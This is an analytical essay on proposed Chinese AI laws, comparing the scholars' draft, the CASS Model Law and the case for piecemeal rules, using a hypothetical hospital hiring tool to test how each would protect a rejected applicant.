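The draft is friendly to the AI industry. Article 4 commits the state to "inclusive and prudential" supervision, a stock phrase in Chinese policy for letting a new industry grow and intervening cautiously when problems appear. A chapter on development provides for public computing power, open government data and tax credits. Under Article 93, a firm that runs an effective compliance system and cooperates with investigators could have its penalties reduced or cancelled. Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter, explains the reasoning in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (*An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility*, 2024), a symposium in Beihang University's social-science journal. Zhang sees China as near the front in AI but still catching up, and therefore thinks the law should leave firms some room for error.

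Article 24 would help developers most directly. They could train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment, provided that the use differs from the work's original purpose, does not affect its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Cheng Ying, another drafter, reports in the symposium that Chinese developers train mostly on foreign open datasets, largely because copyright prevents them from using good Chinese collections. Developers would also have to mark the source conspicuously, which is hard because a model's answer may draw on millions of texts at once. If a developer published a list of its sources, novelists could learn that it had used their books and object that the model's imitations compete with the originals. Most disputes would probably concern this competition.

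Article 61 requires regulators to grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do. The draft itself defines only one more strictly regulated class, "critical AI". This includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models (large models that others build on) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Regulators would set the detailed standards and update them as the technology changes. Zhang argues that this avoids uniform rules and spares ordinary developers.

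Song Hualin (2025), an administrative lawyer at Nankai University, supports this division of labour in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*. Song would have statutes define the tiers broadly and agencies fill in the standards through open procedures. Song also warns that regulators may choose poor indicators and neglect whatever they grade as low-risk. The number of parameters is a doubtful indicator, because a small model can reject job applicants as unfairly as a large one.

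The draft also has special rules for nine uses of AI. Government bodies, courts and doctors could use AI decisions only as a reference. The health app in the warfarin example would need a medical licence if its answers counted as medical services. Developers of "general AI" would have to report their safety assessments and make the AI safe through value alignment, meaning methods that bring a system's behaviour into line with human values. The draft defines general AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that are useful in many fields, so today's large language models seem to qualify.

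Existing ministries would enforce these rules, each in its own field, under a coordinating body. They could question people, copy records, inspect premises and, with approval, seize equipment. A firm that refused to correct a breach would face a fine of up to 1 million yuan. For serious breaches, the maximum would be 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

### A hiring tool under the draft

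Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model and sells it to hospitals. The tool scores applications and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring ones. The software company is the provider, the hospitals are the users, and a nurse whom the tool rejects is neither.

No article specifies whether such a tool is critical AI. Zhang describes this class using the term *人身权益*, which means rights attached to the person, as opposed to property. Losing a job opportunity is mainly an economic loss, but a tool that marked down women or people from a particular province would also offend their dignity. The tool could therefore be classified either way, whereas the European Union's AI Act explicitly lists recruitment software as high-risk. The underlying language model might be critical because of its size, and its developer would then have extra duties even if the software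 company did not.

The classification would change the software company's duties considerably:

| Stage | Any AI product | Extra duties for critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess risks, including bias; set up human supervision and audits | Create a security unit and name a responsible person |
| Registration | Only where another rule requires it | Register within seven working days of the regulator's notice |
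| In use | Repeat the assessment after major changes; keep reports for three years | Assess risks every year and report to the regulator; give users the means to supervise the system effectively |
| After an incident | Act immediately; report major incidents | Follow an emergency plan and report promptly |

The duty that matters most to the nurse is the assessment of bias, which is fairly weak for ordinary AI. The company may do the assessment itself and need not publish the report. A tool that had learned from past appointments to prefer men could pass if nobody tested for that preference.

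The nurse would also learn little from the right to know in Article 33, because the provider has to explain a product's functions, main workings, limitations and risks only to users, and here the user is the hospital. Article 37 requires employers to tell workers about AI when they sign a contract, and forbids dismissing or punishing workers on the basis of AI alone, but neither protection covers an applicant who never receives a contract.

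Article 35 is much more useful because it covers anyone whose interests AI may significantly affect. The nurse could demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and ask for a new decision with human involvement. But the article directs these demands to the AI provider, not to the hospital that is hiring. The software company can explain the score, but it can't make the hospital interview anyone. The PIPL deals with this better because its rule on automated decisions binds whoever handles the personal information, which would normally include the hospital. The drafters could close the gap by extending Article 35 to users who make decisions about other people.

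A hospital could also avoid part of Article 35 by having a clerk approve each rejection. The decision would no longer be made by the machine alone, even if the clerk took only two seconds to approve it. Article 9 requires developers and providers to set up human supervision, but does not say how attentive the supervisor must be.

If the software company refused a request, it would have to give reasons, and the nurse could sue. Under Article 92, public prosecutors and consumer organisations could also sue over breaches that affect many people. This would help in discrimination cases, since one rejected nurse cannot see a pattern that appears only across thousands of applications. If the tool were critical AI and the nurse claimed damages, the provider would have to prove it was not at fault.

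### Han on the scope of the law

In a contribution to the Beihang symposium, Han argues that the law should cover the whole chain from development to use. The EU's AI Act applies when a system is put on the market or into service. Han considers this limit suited to product liability, not to regulation, and notes that the PIPL and other Chinese laws already cover the whole process. Under Han's approach, a regulator could examine the hiring tool's training data before the first sale.

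Han would exempt pure research, because duties such as risk assessment would burden university laboratories. The law would cover development only if it aimed at a product or service for others. It is harder to tell at the start of a project than afterwards whether it falls under the law. Researchers who score job applications for an academic paper and later start a company would not have kept the records that the draft requires of developers.

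Han also worries that defining AI simply as the simulation of human intelligence would cover much ordinary automation. Han's solution, which closely matches Article 94 of the draft, is to add a list of uses to the definition, namely prediction, recommendation, decision-making and content generation. This narrows the definition less than Han suggests, because even a simple filter that rejects every applicant without a nursing licence makes decisions. A court would still have to ask whether the filter simulates intelligence.

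Article 95, which exempts free, open-source AI from the law, has larger consequences. Han defends the exemption by arguing that people who give a model away cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. But a company could then train a model powerful enough to count as critical AI, release it as free, open-source AI and escape the law's safety duties. Han's argument is a good reason not to blame the company for later misuse, but the company does control whether it tests the model before release. The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions on AI disputes also favour open source, but their concession is narrower than an exemption from regulation. The legal scholar Shen Weixing explains in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that they relieve open source of liability.

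Han's two other exemptions are less controversial. Military AI would have separate rules because armed forces cannot report to civilian regulators. Personal and household use would stay under the Civil Code, since Han thinks an AI law should focus on relationships in which one side has much greater digital capability than the other, such as that between a hospital and a nurse.

Han does not discuss risk tiers in this piece and seems not to have defended them elsewhere, so the case for the draft's tiers rests on Zhang's arguments. Han assumes that China should have a single AI law and opposes splitting it into rules for algorithms, computing power and data, arguing that this would defeat the law's purpose and blur its boundary with internet law. The hiring tool example supports Han's view. The tool's unfairness may come from old hiring data, the way the model weighs that data and the hospital's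 decision to reject people automatically. A regulator who looked at only one of these could miss the problem.

### The AI Model Law

A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already published a rival proposal, the AI Model Law (人工智能示范法). Concordia AI organised the English version in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The second version followed on 16 April 2024, a month after the scholars' draft, and its drafters came from one company and 20 academies and universities, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

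Zhou Hui, of the academy's law institute, describes the second version in the Beihang symposium. It has a "negative list" of activities that need a permit before they begin. Providers whose activities are not on the list would only have to file details with the regulator once their service reached a certain number of users. Research and development outside the list would need no filing. Zhou argues that unclear risk grades would create uncertainty for companies and raise their costs.

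If recruitment were on the list, the software company would know before writing any code that it needed a permit. Under the scholars' draft, it might have to wait for a regulator to decide whether its product was critical. But a list protects people only from dangers its drafters foresaw. The filing threshold could also miss the hiring tool if regulators counted its customers as the users, because 50 hospitals might use it to screen a million applicants. A better threshold would count the people a system affects.

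*中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配*, a June 2026 essay in a Chinese University of Hong Kong journal, objects more broadly to building a law around lists of risks, arguing that such lists treat AI as uniform and overlook differences in ability and setting. This is a fair warning against a long list, but a legislature could reasonably require permits for a few specific uses and leave the rest alone.

The two proposals also differ on who should regulate. The Model Law would create a single national AI authority to prevent several agencies from regulating the same activity. The scholars' draft would leave the hiring tool to several ministries, perhaps including those for the internet and for labour. Labour officials know more about hiring, but overlap between regulators is a real problem. Cheng Ying reports that companies already struggle to tell where the evaluation of a model ends and ethics review begins.

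In a December 2024 lecture, Zhou criticised ethics review as abstract and case-by-case, questioned how representative and neutral the experts were, and said he preferred clear rules, according to a summary by Nanchang University's law school. The scholars' draft relies more on ethics review, and Zhang says the drafters deliberately put ethics first among the law's principles. A rule requiring the provider to compare rejection rates for men and women would help the nurse more than a general commitment to dignity.

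The Model Law seems more careful about open source. Under certain conditions, it would reduce or remove the liability of those who offer free, open-source AI, instead of excluding such AI altogether. A regulator could make pre-release testing one of those conditions.

In October 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and three of the university's research institutes published a third proposed AI law. Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) say that it responds to companies' complaints about compliance, including duplicate requirements, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

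### One law or separate rules

Zhang Linghan has since made a good case for the piecemeal approach that a general law would supplement. Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) praises China's "small, fast and targeted" rules, which build on one another and respond to problems that people can already observe, such as opaque recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots. Zhang's emphasis has changed, but Zhang still expects a more comprehensive law eventually.

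Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would also write separate rules before a general law. In a *Legal Daily* interview of July 2026, Zhi argues that uses of AI differ so much that a law covering them all could end up as empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments can provide the experience needed to write a good one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe how local trials in self-driving cars and finance developed into national standards.

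The hiring tool shows the main weakness of this approach. The Interim Measures probably do not cover a product sold only to hospitals and not to the public, and no AI-specific statute requires the software company to test the tool for bias before selling it. A general law would cover the tool even if there had been no scandal over hiring.

Another weakness is that the Interim Measures are ministerial rules, which rank below statutes passed by the legislature. The lawyer Zeng Lin explains in Zhong Yiming's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that a court can use them to judge how much care a provider should have taken, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether training on a book infringed copyright. An exception like Article 24 therefore needs a change in the law itself. Zhi partly accepts this and would raise the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment to a higher legal level when the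 time is right.

Most of these scholars favour some combination. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, recommend general provisions, then specific ones, with controls that vary by use. Cheng Ying would keep the general law broad and leave details on self-driving cars and medical AI to their own sectors. Zheng Zhifeng, who also helped write the scholars' draft, would include typical problems from each field but let other laws override the general rules. Such a framework may add little. If a general law required hospitals to be fair and left the rest to later rules, it would not help the nurse until someone wrote those rules.

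The government is now pursuing both courses. In its 2023 plan, the State Council planned to submit a draft AI law to the legislature. Its May 2026 plan calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development", but the legislature's plan sets no date for any review. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law alongside rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

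Separate legislation is moving faster. In August 2026, the legislature reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Sorting by risk is also advancing without a general law. China Briefing describes a draft national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications, published in July 2026 and open for comment until September 2027. Such a standard could help the software company assess the risk of its hiring tool, but only legislation could give the nurse a right to challenge the result.
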